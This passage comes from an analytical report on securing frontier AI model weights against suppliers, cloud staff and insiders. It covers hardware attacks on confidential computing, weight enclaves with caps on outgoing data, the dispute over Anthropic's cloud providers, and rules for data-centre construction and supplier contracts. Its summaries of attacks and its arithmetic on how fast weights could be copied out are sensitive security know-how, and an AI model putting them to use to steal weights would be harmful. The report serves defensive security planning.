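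The slowdown also depended on the length of the answers. With eight accelerators, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens.

Asad and Grunseid made like-for-like comparisons and published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, although their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in showing that the protection reduces performance only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses than theirs on an older accelerator, with output falling by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. The two studies used different models and software, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the chip.

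For the 7,200 accelerators in the invented order, a loss of 3% would be like switching off 216 of them. A developer would probably accept that to protect its best model. The 13% loss in training may not hold for a frontier model, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and a frontier model trains on thousands. With protection on, network cards couldn't exchange data directly with the accelerators' memory, so traffic between servers had to take a slower route through the processors. A large training run may therefore lose more than 13%. New hardware that follows an emerging standard called TDISP may allow the direct exchange, but it wasn't available on the system they tested.

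### Attacks that need a hand inside the server

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks broke Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main protections for ordinary server processors.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access and about $1,000 of equipment; works on older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, including the keys that sign attestations |
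| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a device costing under $50; DDR4 | Intel SGX memory, which the attacker could read and change; attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment; newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device costing under $200; DDR5 | Confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX, including their attestation; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent |

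The prices for the first two come from the test-equipment company Keysight (2025). They matter because only a well-funded attacker would have paid what earlier research estimated for such equipment, which *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports was around $170,000.

TEE.fail is the most relevant to model weights. Once Chuang and colleagues had the attestation key from one fully updated Intel machine, they could sign false attestations for any machine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran work on an unprotected accelerator. In the start-up process described above, the key service would have received an attestation that looked valid and released the key to the weights.

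Without entering the data centre, a thief could buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key and try to pass the server off as one the developer rents, though he would also need the encrypted weights. To prevent this, the key service should accept only individual chips on a list of those the developer has rented. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel says the owners of machines can use certificates to show which ones they control. A list doesn't help if the attacker tampers with a machine on the list.

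*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible. It reports a device that runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. A technician who replaces a faulty memory module already has enough time to install it.

Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to stop these attacks. Intel declined to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap and Battering RAM, though it said an extra integrity check on its newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies said the same about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A software update can't solve the underlying problem, which is that the processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text and can't verify that the data it reads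 back is current. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that changing how the processor encrypts memory requires new hardware.

The vendors have a reasonable point, because machines in a tightly guarded cloud data centre are harder to attack this way than machines elsewhere, as *TEE Anchor* notes. But the guards work for the cloud company, so a developer worried about that company's staff can't rely on the guards to keep the interposer out. Confidential computing on today's processors therefore protects much better against administrators with software access than against technicians with physical access.

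### Attacks that need only software

AMD's protection has also failed against software attacks that a server's administrator could carry out. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany described StackWarp, a flaw that lets someone who controls the server run code inside a confidential virtual machine. It affects five generations of AMD processors. AMD rated it medium severity and had already released most of the fixes, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

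Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, went further. The attacker has to control the motherboard's firmware, but AMD's design assumes that this firmware may be hostile, because cloud companies manage it. The attack worked every time and could switch a virtual machine into debug mode after attestation, when the key service had approved the machine. AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In September the researchers published a related attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026) says the attack lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge attestations.

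A key service can refuse to send weights to a machine whose firmware lacks the latest fixes, but this works only if the machine reports its firmware version accurately. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker who has this secret can claim any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. That disclosure doesn't make attestations from these processors trustworthy, so a developer should keep its weights off them.

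Step 5 of the start-up can fail even when the client has checked a genuine machine. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert the connection after the check, so that the client sends its secrets to a compromised machine. His team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. A developer that built its key service on the same protocol could send the key to a compromised machine.

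Researchers tend to publish successful attacks, and attacks on AMD dominate this list partly because some teams chose to study AMD. Even so, the record is bad enough that a developer shouldn't rely on confidential computing alone to protect a frontier model. Confidential computing is still worth a 3% slowdown because a thief then has to prepare a specialised attack instead of just copying the memory.

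### Weight enclaves and a cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues want a developer at SL5 to run its most sensitive models in weight enclaves. A weight enclave is an isolated network, inside a single building, for the systems that use the weights directly. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there. Researchers can't try out code interactively in the enclave, so most experiments have to run elsewhere.

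They also want more secure accelerators than today's. The accelerator itself should control which memory the rest of the server can read, so that a compromised processor can't override it. Accelerators should encrypt everything they send one another. Tamper protection should cover every part that holds unencrypted data, and might erase secrets when it detects an intrusion. Such protection would counter the interposer attacks more directly than posting a guard at the door.

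Signed software can still leak data if an attacker runs individually harmless operations in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or that developers could combine many operations into a few larger programs and check those thoroughly. Their draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and research.

Before accepting a delivery, the developer should test a sample of the accelerators to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for design faults, which affect every chip, but is likely to miss tampering with only a few. If one of 7,200 accelerators has a hidden change, a random sample of 100 has a 1.4% chance of including it.

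The last barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Suppose the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second. Copying them out would take about 23 days, even if nobody noticed the theft. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so the same limit allows about 250,000 tokens per second. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the enclave can serve about 5,000 users at once. That might be enough for a developer's own researchers, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users.

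A thief could shorten the 23 days to about six by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, as someone did with the leaked Mistral model. If ten enclaves held the same weights, copying a different tenth from each would take little more than two days. Combining the two methods would reduce the time to 14 hours. The developer therefore has to set the limit for all its enclaves together and be able to detect a theft within hours. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet proposed a specific limit.

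The limit would also make it hard to train one model at several sites, because a single exchange of updates as large as the model would take another 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the developer carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, but they acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible.

A cap on outbound data is mainly useful against outside hackers and employees who have a login but no physical access. It does little against a cloud company that runs the cap itself, because the company could take the weights by connecting another cable, using the management network or carrying out a drive. The developer can reduce this risk by owning the limiter, sealing it and inspecting the cables, but the company would still have physical access to the building. Encryption inside the accelerator would protect the weights better, because the company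 couldn't read the data it took.

### Security features that reveal plans

Developers need to request these features from chip makers well before tape-out, and the requests can reveal a developer's plans. A request for very fast encryption between chips suggests that the developer will spread its models across many chips. An ordered list of approved operations would come close to describing the model.

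The developer can ask for a general mechanism and keep the details to itself. For example, the chip maker could build firmware that enforces any signed list of operations, and the developer could write the list after the chips arrive. Several developers could also submit common requirements through a body such as the SL5 Task Force, so that the chip maker couldn't tell which of them wanted a particular feature. Joint requests would probably take longer to agree on, and a chip maker that also builds models would still learn which threats its rivals are worried about.

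### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) then in force, a model held to the ASL-3 security standard should be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights. The attackers covered included "corporate espionage teams", but not state-backed programmes that target Anthropic specifically or "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

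Habryka argued that Anthropic's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could then extract the weights. Since the policy covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at cloud companies, he concluded that Anthropic was violating it.

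Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security team, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka offered no evidence that any cloud company had tried this or planned to, but his argument didn't need any because it was about whether Anthropic could withstand such an attempt. Clinton replied that Anthropic could but didn't explain how, so outsiders can't judge the claim. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors make Habryka's technical claim more plausible, though Anthropic also runs on Amazon's and Google's own chips, and there is much less public research on those.

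It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy covers a cloud technician who acts on his employer's orders. He belongs to a corporate espionage team, which the policy covers, but he can also reach systems that process the weights, so he resembles the insiders it excludes. Anthropic appears to have written its definition of an insider with its own staff in mind. It could settle the question by saying whether the definition includes a supplier's employees.

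The cloud companies have strong reasons not to steal model weights. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and a proven theft would drive away their other customers, so an executive is unlikely to order one. These reasons are weaker for an employee who hopes to sell the weights, and they don't make the machines harder to break into. Audit rights could give Anthropic a better chance of catching such an employee.

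### Rival hosts and customers' own buildings

Google and Amazon host Claude and also train models that compete with it. Clinton said the same protections apply to every host, so this is also Anthropic's answer on hosting by rivals. But each host may hold a complete copy of the weights, so a thief can target the one with the weakest security. A developer could limit its newest model to one or two hosts and let the rest run older ones.

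Some developers also place models in their customers' buildings. In April 2025 Google announced that customers could run Gemini in their own data centres on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, using confidential computing to protect both Google's model and the customer's data. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

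A customer has even more opportunity than a cloud company to tamper with a machine, because it controls the room and may have only a few racks to watch. If the site has no outside connection, the machine can't contact the developer's key service, so the developer has to leave one in the building, where the customer could attack it too. A key that expires after a few months would limit the damage only if the customer hadn't already extracted the weights.

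A host's strong security can outweigh the risk of running a model on machines the developer doesn't control. A laboratory that guards nuclear weapons secrets may well protect a model better than an ordinary cloud data centre would. A commercial customer with just a locked server room probably won't, so the developer should supply that customer only with a model whose loss the developer could tolerate.

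### Repairs, diagnostics and discarded parts

When a server crashes, it may save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the cause. The dump can contain weights, users' conversations or keys. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. Microsoft first said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump that its staff had moved to a less protected network. In 2024 it admitted it had never found a dump containing the key. The theory may be wrong, but Microsoft's engineers evidently thought such a leak was possible.

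The safest setting is to save no memory dumps from machines that hold weights, but this makes rare faults harder to find. As a compromise, the developer can keep dumps inside its own protected area, extract the error messages and send only those to the supplier.

Telemetry, the measurements that machines send to their maker or operator, contains no weights but can reveal a lot about the work. Temperatures and power use show when a training run starts and stops. Detailed performance records resemble the traces that can reveal a model's structure. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling software turns off detailed tracing in protected mode to prevent leaks from protected memory. They had to enable a debug mode to measure individual instructions. A supplier's engineer may ask to enable such a mode during a difficult repair, and the developer should remove the weights before agreeing.

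For remote support, the developer's staff can type the commands while the supplier's engineer watches a shared screen and gives advice, so the engineer needs no password. If the engineer has to work directly on the machine, their account should expire when the job ends. Thiergart and colleagues would require a fully vetted employee to escort any vendor in the areas that hold protected systems, and to log everything the vendor does. Escorting one visit a week is easy to arrange, but a developer with thousands of accelerators and several failures a day would need enough vetted escorts for every shift.

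Failed drives need careful disposal because a drive that no longer works in a server may still be readable in a laboratory. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business $35 million over its disposal of old equipment. The business had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold them, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. Many of the devices could have encrypted their contents, but the business had not switched the feature on.

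If the developer encrypts every drive from the first day, it can make the data on a failed drive unreadable by deleting the key. It should still shred drives that have held weights, in case someone copied the key or set up the encryption badly. Some server makers offer contracts that let customers keep failed drives, so the developer doesn't have to return them to get replacements.

Failed accelerators are harder to withhold from the chip maker. Their main memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the board around them may have permanent memory that holds logs, settings or keys. The chip maker also wants faulty parts back so it can find out why they failed. Suppose 2% of the 7,200 accelerators fail in a year and each costs $30,000. Destroying all 144 would cost about $4.3 million in lost replacements, and the chip maker might never discover a fault that affects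 the rest.

A developer could return most faulty chips after erasing their permanent memory and destroy only those it can't erase. Before a chip leaves the building, the developer should also remove it from the key service's list of approved machines. Otherwise somebody could repair the chip, attach it to another server and use its genuine identity to request the weights.

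## Building and equipping data centres without revealing how they are defended

Outside firms design, build and wire the data centre that holds a model's weights. Their drawings show where the cameras point, which doors have alarms and where the network cables leave the building. A developer can't hide the building itself, so it has to decide which facts about it are worth keeping secret.

### What satellite images and permits reveal

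Epoch AI, an American research organisation, began publishing estimates for the largest US AI data centres in November 2025. Its researchers combine satellite images with permits and company announcements. The most useful objects in the images are the fans and chillers, which stand outside the buildings or on their roofs because AI chips produce so much heat. The number and size of the fans roughly indicate how much heat they remove, and therefore how much electricity the building uses. Epoch AI warned that an estimate based on cooling equipment alone could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction.

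For the 13-megawatt hall in the invented order, that error would give a range of 6.5 to 26 megawatts, enough for 3,600 to 14,400 accelerators by the earlier arithmetic.

An outsider can narrow the range using the air-quality permit that US operators usually need for their diesel backup generators, because the application lists how many there are and how large. Suppose it lists seven 2.5-megawatt generators, one of them a spare. The other six can supply 15 megawatts. If cooling and lighting add about 15% to what the racks use, the racks draw 13 megawatts, which is the correct figure. The outsider can work this out without seeing the chillers, so building a screen around them would achieve very little. The estimate could still be wrong if the operator had bought extra generators for a later expansion, but a developer shouldn't rely on that.

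Neither source shows which chips a facility contains or where its guards are posted. The table sorts facility information by how long a developer can expect to keep it secret from a determined outsider.

| Information | How an outsider could learn it | What secrecy can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Location, size and approximate power | Satellite images, land records, permits | Very little once construction starts |
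| Chip type | Announcements, suppliers' staff | A delay, often until the developer announces it |
| Delivery dates | Freight bookings, suppliers' files | A delay until the racks arrive |
| Which customer uses which hall | Leases, staff, visitors | A delay, sometimes of years |
| Floor plans of secure rooms | The files of firms that worked on them | Lasting protection if few firms hold them |
| Network and management-system diagrams | The same | The same |
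| Camera and guard arrangements | Installers' files; partly by watching the site | Lasting protection for what isn't visible, if the routines change |
| Cable routes | Installers' files; outside the site, utility records | Lasting protection indoors, less outside |

### How the US government builds secret rooms

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) is the main set of US government rules for building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where people handle the government's most sensitive intelligence. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs in the United States, along with similar rooms for special military programmes, to comply with the directive by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). The SL5 Task Force's target date falls at about the same time, so AI companies may have to compete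 with the government for experienced builders.

Some of these rules reflect an expensive failure at the US embassy in Moscow. Starting in 1979, the United States let Soviet workers build much of a new embassy building. The workers made concrete parts away from the site, where Americans couldn't watch, and the structure turned out to be full of listening devices. The US government stopped the work in 1985. It eventually removed the top two floors, and vetted American workers built four new ones. The building opened in 2000. Searching the finished concrete was much harder than supervising its manufacture would have been.

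For facilities built under ICD 705, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) advises project teams to agree their security plans before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers who may enter the site, how the team protects its drawings and what happens if someone breaks the rules. A separate accrediting official must approve the plan before the construction contract is awarded.

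The construction security plan should protect the project without describing the finished defences. Adamo Security, which sells services for building SCIFs, recommends leaving design criteria out of the plan in *Five tips for creating an effective and clear CSP*. This is good advice for AI developers too, because gate guards and contractors need to read the site rules but don't need to know how thick the walls are.

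The rules for workers depend on the country. In the United States, American companies must do the design and general construction, using citizens, permanent residents or certain other people with protected legal status. These workers don't all need security clearances, but those entering a SCIF that is already operating need a clearance or a cleared escort. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) is stricter about the alarms that protect classified information, allowing only citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check to install or maintain them.

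The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires people with clearances to do the "finish work" at overseas sites. This work includes closing and sealing the walls, laying floors and painting, and is restricted presumably because whoever closes a wall has the last good chance to hide something inside it. Plans for overseas sites must also explain how the team will securely buy, ship, store or inspect building materials. Inside the United States, the accrediting official can impose similar procedures where the location calls for them.

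Plans that identify a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) must not go over the internet unencrypted. The Department of Defense tells designers not to mark the SCIF's location on planning or construction documents. With the security manager's approval, they can label the room "Controlled Area" or something similarly vague.

Another rule covers weaknesses in TEMPEST protection, which stops equipment from leaking information through its electromagnetic emissions. A description of a weakness is classified if it names the place, but unclassified if it gives only an identification number that nobody can connect to the place. A developer could easily do the same by giving each secure room a random number and keeping the list that matches numbers to rooms on its own computers. If an alarm company's repair report then listed a failed sensor in room 4817, a thief who stole the report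 wouldn't know which room that was.

### What the SL5 Standard takes from these rules

Thiergart and colleagues adopt parts of ICD 705 for the areas where a developer processes or stores its most sensitive information. They leave the exact selection open, since a developer worried only about stolen weights and keys needs less than one also worried about sabotage and stolen algorithmic insights. Their summary includes:

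- continuous walls, floors and ceilings that block sound, normally without windows
- shielding against radio emissions, and power equipment that stops anyone from reading activity off the electricity supply
- alarms on every entrance, with guards arriving within 5 or 15 minutes depending on how the material is stored
- hardened, alarmed channels for network cables that leave the secure area

Thiergart and colleagues require protected channels for all cable traffic from the enclaves that hold model weights, including encrypted traffic between buildings. This is stricter than the government's rule for SCIFs, which requires protected channels only for unencrypted traffic.

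Their summary doesn't mention a construction security plan, rules for drawings or checks on construction workers. They may expect developers to find these in the government documents they cite. Naming these measures in the summary would still be better, because they have to be in place before the architect starts work.

The government also separates the person who runs site security from the official who accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues would let the developer's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the room. A site security manager who did both jobs would be judging their own work, possibly while their employer was waiting to install billions of dollars' worth of chips. The draft lists the value of private self-certification as an open question. Until that is resolved, a developer could at least hire an outside inspector with no stake in the opening date.

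Copying the government's rules in full would be a mistake. Adamo Security warns that requiring workers to be citizens when permanent residents would be acceptable raises costs and can delay a project, because fewer contractors qualify. Under ICD 705, a team needs a waiver even to exceed the standard, and must document the risk that justifies it. A similar rule would help a developer avoid spending its security budget on vetting people for low-risk work, such as paving the car park.

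### Dividing the work among contractors

A developer can let most contractors treat the secure area as an empty box. The main architect needs its outside dimensions, its weight and the points where pipes and cables enter. A small vetted team can design what goes inside.

| Firm | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Main architect | Outline of the secure area, floor loads, fire exits | Equipment layout, camera positions |
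| Electrical contractor | Load and supply routes for each hall, including sudden swings | Customer names, network diagrams |
| Cooling contractor | Heat output, pipe routes, temperature limits | Chip type, alarm and camera wiring |
| Network installer | Numbered cables and the two ends of each | What the cables carry, how the equipment is configured |
| Camera and alarm installer | Positions of its own devices | Guard rosters, alarm response plans |
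| Equipment vendor | Space, power and connections for its machines | Plans of the rest of the building |

Builders have a practical reason to resist this, because contractors on a large project usually combine their drawings in a shared digital model so that software can find places where a pipe would run through a cable tray. If every firm can download the whole model, the divisions in the table don't limit what each one can see. The developer can host the model itself, show each firm only the layers it needs, and have a vetted coordinator check for clashes. The coordinator might then tell the cooling contractor to move a pipe 20 centimetres to the left without revealing that a camera cable is in the way. This takes longer than sharing the whole model.

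Secure government projects centralise questions similarly. According to the Society of American Military Engineers (2026), the site security manager is the main, and often the only, contact for anything to do with the secure space. Its presentation also lists secure servers and controlled file transfers among the requirements for architects, and notes the cost of passing such requirements on to small businesses. A developer that wants a five-person firm to design one staircase could save that firm the expense by lending it a computer or giving it drawings that contain only the staircase.

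Firefighters and building inspectors need more information for safety reasons. Firefighters have to know about batteries, gas-based fire suppression and locked exits before an emergency, so the developer should show them the real plans and agree with them where to keep copies. Inspectors need to check the secure area. Where the law permits, they could read the sensitive drawings on site instead of adding them to a public file.

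### Management networks and building controls

The plans for the management network, which administrators use to configure, restart and repair the machines, may deserve the most protection. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2026 as SP 800-239, divides the computing environment into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. Administrators in the management zone reach each server's baseboard management controller, the small separate computer described earlier, over an "out-of-band" network, which is separate from the servers' ordinary traffic.

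Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers that leak passwords, give outsiders full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller to the server. An intruder with a diagram of this network would therefore know which connection to look for first.

The draft treats suppliers mainly as a source of tampered goods. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers may target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or commit sabotage, and they describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. They also warn that contractors could misuse their access. But they give no guidance on what a data-centre owner should tell its suppliers or withhold from them. They leave the building, its power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related project, which may fill this gap.

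One of their recommendations, that operators provide continuous, real-time monitoring and compliance results, could create a new disclosure problem. They say these results would give users, operators and exporters "unprecedented transparency" into security. Customers have good reason to want evidence of a data centre's security, but a live list of failed checks would also help a thief. An operator should therefore show most outsiders only a summary, after fixing the faults.

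The public comment period on NIST's draft ended on 25 September. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that other NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts. If this one does too, its lack of advice on disclosure will matter more, because companies tend to prioritise requirements that auditors check over unwritten ones.

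The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting management networks in "Tier 0", the group of systems that get the strongest protection because whoever controls them controls nearly everything else. The operator would isolate the network, restrict the routes to each controller and vet the companies that write the controllers' firmware.

Building-control systems, which run the chillers, power equipment and sometimes the doors, need similar treatment. Their vendors often want a permanent remote connection to spot faults early. A developer can let readings flow out through a device that physically carries data in only one direction. The cooling vendor would see a pump overheating but couldn't send a command back. If the vendor needs to change a setting, the operator can open a connection to that one system for an hour, record the session and then close it. Pumps and doors should be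 on separate networks, so that a password stolen from a cooling engineer can't be used to unlock the doors.

The readings sent to suppliers also need limits. A chiller company can usually do its job with data from its own chillers, and may not need to know the load on each rack.

Attackers can also get in through the accounts that contractors use for paperwork. In 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from the American retailer Target after obtaining a refrigeration contractor's login. The contractor said it used its connection for billing, contracts and project management, and didn't control Target's cooling remotely. Target needed to separate the contractor's paperwork system from the network that led to its tills, because isolating the refrigerators wouldn't have stopped the thieves.

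### Code names and silence at the town hall

Developers often approach landowners and local officials through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and give the project a code name. Buying through an intermediary can conceal who the customer is, as SR-7 suggests, and also stops landowners from raising their prices. Both benefits shrink quickly once construction starts and staff from a large technology company begin to visit.

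A code name can help a thief if every supplier uses the same one. Someone with files stolen from the server assembler and the building operator could search both for "Project Heron" and work out which hall holds the racks. Giving each supplier a different name avoids this, though the developer's staff then need a list of which name each supplier uses.

Confidentiality agreements with local governments are more controversial. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from obtaining records of how much water Google's data centres there used, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city gave up in December 2022. The records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

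In 2025, officials in Pima County, Arizona, were bound by a confidentiality agreement over a proposed data centre called Project Blue. The news site Arizona Luminaria found a 2023 county memo that named Amazon's cloud business as the intended user. In August 2025, after heavy opposition from residents concerned about water and electricity, the Tucson city council voted unanimously against the project. The agreement had failed to keep the customer's name private, and the secrecy had given opponents another grievance, though it probably wasn't the main reason for the vote.

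Residents and journalists object that such agreements hide facts a community needs to judge a project, including how much water it will use, whether it will raise electricity bills and how much tax the company will avoid. Officials may also negotiate for months before the public hears anything, which leaves little time to change the terms.

Developers say that confidentiality is normal when companies compare sites. If rivals knew about the plans, they could bid for the same land and power, and detailed utility figures could reveal how large a data centre is and how it is cooled. This is a reasonable argument for keeping early talks private, but it is much weaker once the company has bought the land and applied for permits, because rivals can then estimate the data centre's size for themselves.

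Security is a poor reason to withhold a data centre's annual water and electricity totals or its tax agreement, because neither reveals how the site is guarded. Hourly water and electricity readings are more sensitive because they could show when the developer is training a model. A developer could publish the annual totals, the expected peak demand and the tax terms before the local vote, and ask officials to keep only the hourly readings and the security drawings confidential. Competitors would learn very little that they couldn't already work out, and officials would have far fewer secrets to keep.

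## Contracts and checks that bind suppliers

A developer can keep its camera plan from a plumber, but the firm that installs the cameras needs to see it. Once a supplier has sensitive information, the developer depends on that supplier to protect it. A contract can require the supplier to do so, and checks can show whether it does.

### What the contract should say

A supplier's promise to "keep information confidential" leaves many details unspecified, such as who may read the files and when the supplier must delete them. A useful contract covers at least nine points.

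| Term | What it requires | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The supplier uses the information only for the named project | Stop an engineer from learning from it |
| Named recipients | Only people on an agreed list may open the files | Stop someone on the list from talking |
| Storage location | Files stay on agreed systems | Make those systems secure |
| Flow-down | The supplier imposes the same security duties on its subcontractors | Bind a firm that signed nothing |
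| Audit rights | The developer or an outside assessor may inspect premises and records | Find what nobody recorded |
| Notice of breaches | The supplier reports a suspected breach by a fixed deadline | Get the data back |
| Return or destruction | The supplier gives up its copies on a set date | Prove that no copy remains |
| Change of ownership | The supplier gives notice of a sale, and the developer may end access and recover its files | Make the staff forget what they read |
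| Staff movement | Listed engineers stay off rivals' projects for a set time | Stop them from changing employers |

A residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without looking at the documents, can undo the first of these terms. Some technology companies include one in their standard agreements. The clause may be tolerable for a rack drawing, which few people could reproduce from memory. But an algorithmic insight can be short enough to remember easily, so a developer that accepts the clause has in effect licensed every insight it mentions in a meeting.

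The deadline for reporting a breach should run from when the supplier first suspects one, since confirming a theft can take weeks. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires US defence contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Mixpanel sent OpenAI the affected dataset about 16 days after finding intruders in its systems. A report within 72 hours wouldn't have included a full list of the stolen data, but it would have let OpenAI warn its users earlier.

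Limits on staff movement need careful drafting. A chip design company can agree to keep an engineer off a project for the AI developer's rival for six months, because it assigns its own staff. But an agreement between the two companies not to hire each other's engineers can raise antitrust problems. In 2010 the US Justice Department settled an antitrust case against Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies over promises not to approach one another's staff. California law also voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave a job. An engineer who changes employers still has a duty to keep secrets, but a breach is hard to prove.

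A supplier's liability for a leak can be too small to motivate adequate precautions. Suppose a small supplier earns $2 million from a contract that caps its liability at the same amount, and a leak would cost the developer $500 million. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the developer's expected loss is $25 million a year, but the supplier's expected payout is only $100,000. Leaving aside its reputation, the supplier has no financial reason to spend more than $100,000 a year on preventing the leak. Raising the cap helps only up to the amount the supplier could pay before going bankrupt. The contract should therefore specify the precautions the supplier must take, such as separate logins for each customer, and the developer may have to pay for them.

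### Why careless owners lose trade-secret cases

If a supplier misuses a developer's information, the developer may be able to sue for trade-secret theft as well as breach of contract. The trade-secret claim matters most against a third company that received the information, because that company never signed the contract.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's trade-secrets directive and Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act have similar conditions. These conditions are useful because companies don't list their secrets in a public register. Recipients need another way to tell secrets from ordinary business conversation, and courts need evidence that the owner didn't first claim secrecy after losing a customer.

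An owner can lose claims over confidential information by not following its own confidentiality agreement, as happened in *Convolve v. Compaq*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2013. In meetings with the computer maker Compaq and the disk maker Seagate, Convolve described a method for making hard-disk drives quieter and faster. The three companies' confidentiality agreement required Convolve to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that anything it disclosed orally or in a demonstration was confidential. Convolve didn't do this for the disclosures at issue. It argued that everybody in the room had understood the talks to be secret, but the court held the parties to the agreement they had signed, and Convolve lost those claims.

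Co-design happens largely in meetings, so an agreement that protects only marked documents would miss much of what a developer's engineers tell a chip partner at a whiteboard. It's safer to define everything exchanged on the project as confidential and still send the partner a short list of topics after each meeting, which the developer could also keep as a record of what it disclosed.

A confidentiality agreement that expires too early can also defeat a trade secret claim. In *ECT International v. Zwerlein* (1999), a software company had bound an employee to secrecy for one year after he left. A Wisconsin appeals court took this as a sign that the company saw no need for secrecy after that year. Not all courts treat an expired agreement this way, but a developer has no reason to take the chance. A three-year agreement signed at the start of a chip project could expire while the chip is still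 in service, so the duty of secrecy should last as long as the information remains secret.

Even a perfect agreement leaves gaps. Trade-secret law permits independent discovery, and it generally permits reverse engineering a lawfully bought product. After a leak, a court can award damages or order one rival to stop using the insight, but it can't do much about the other firms that have already read it.

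### Checking a supplier before it receives anything

A developer can't inspect every supplier, so it should start by listing them and ranking them by how much damage a leak from each could do, not by how much it would suffer if deliveries stopped. A two-person architecture practice that drew the secure rooms is easy to replace, but it holds more sensitive information than a company that sells thousands of cables.

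The inventory in the SL5 Standard covers only direct suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to look into "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". The Mercor attack, which began two suppliers further back, illustrates the risk. A developer can identify indirect suppliers by asking each critical supplier to list everyone who will handle the files. The contract can then require the supplier to get permission before adding anyone to that list.

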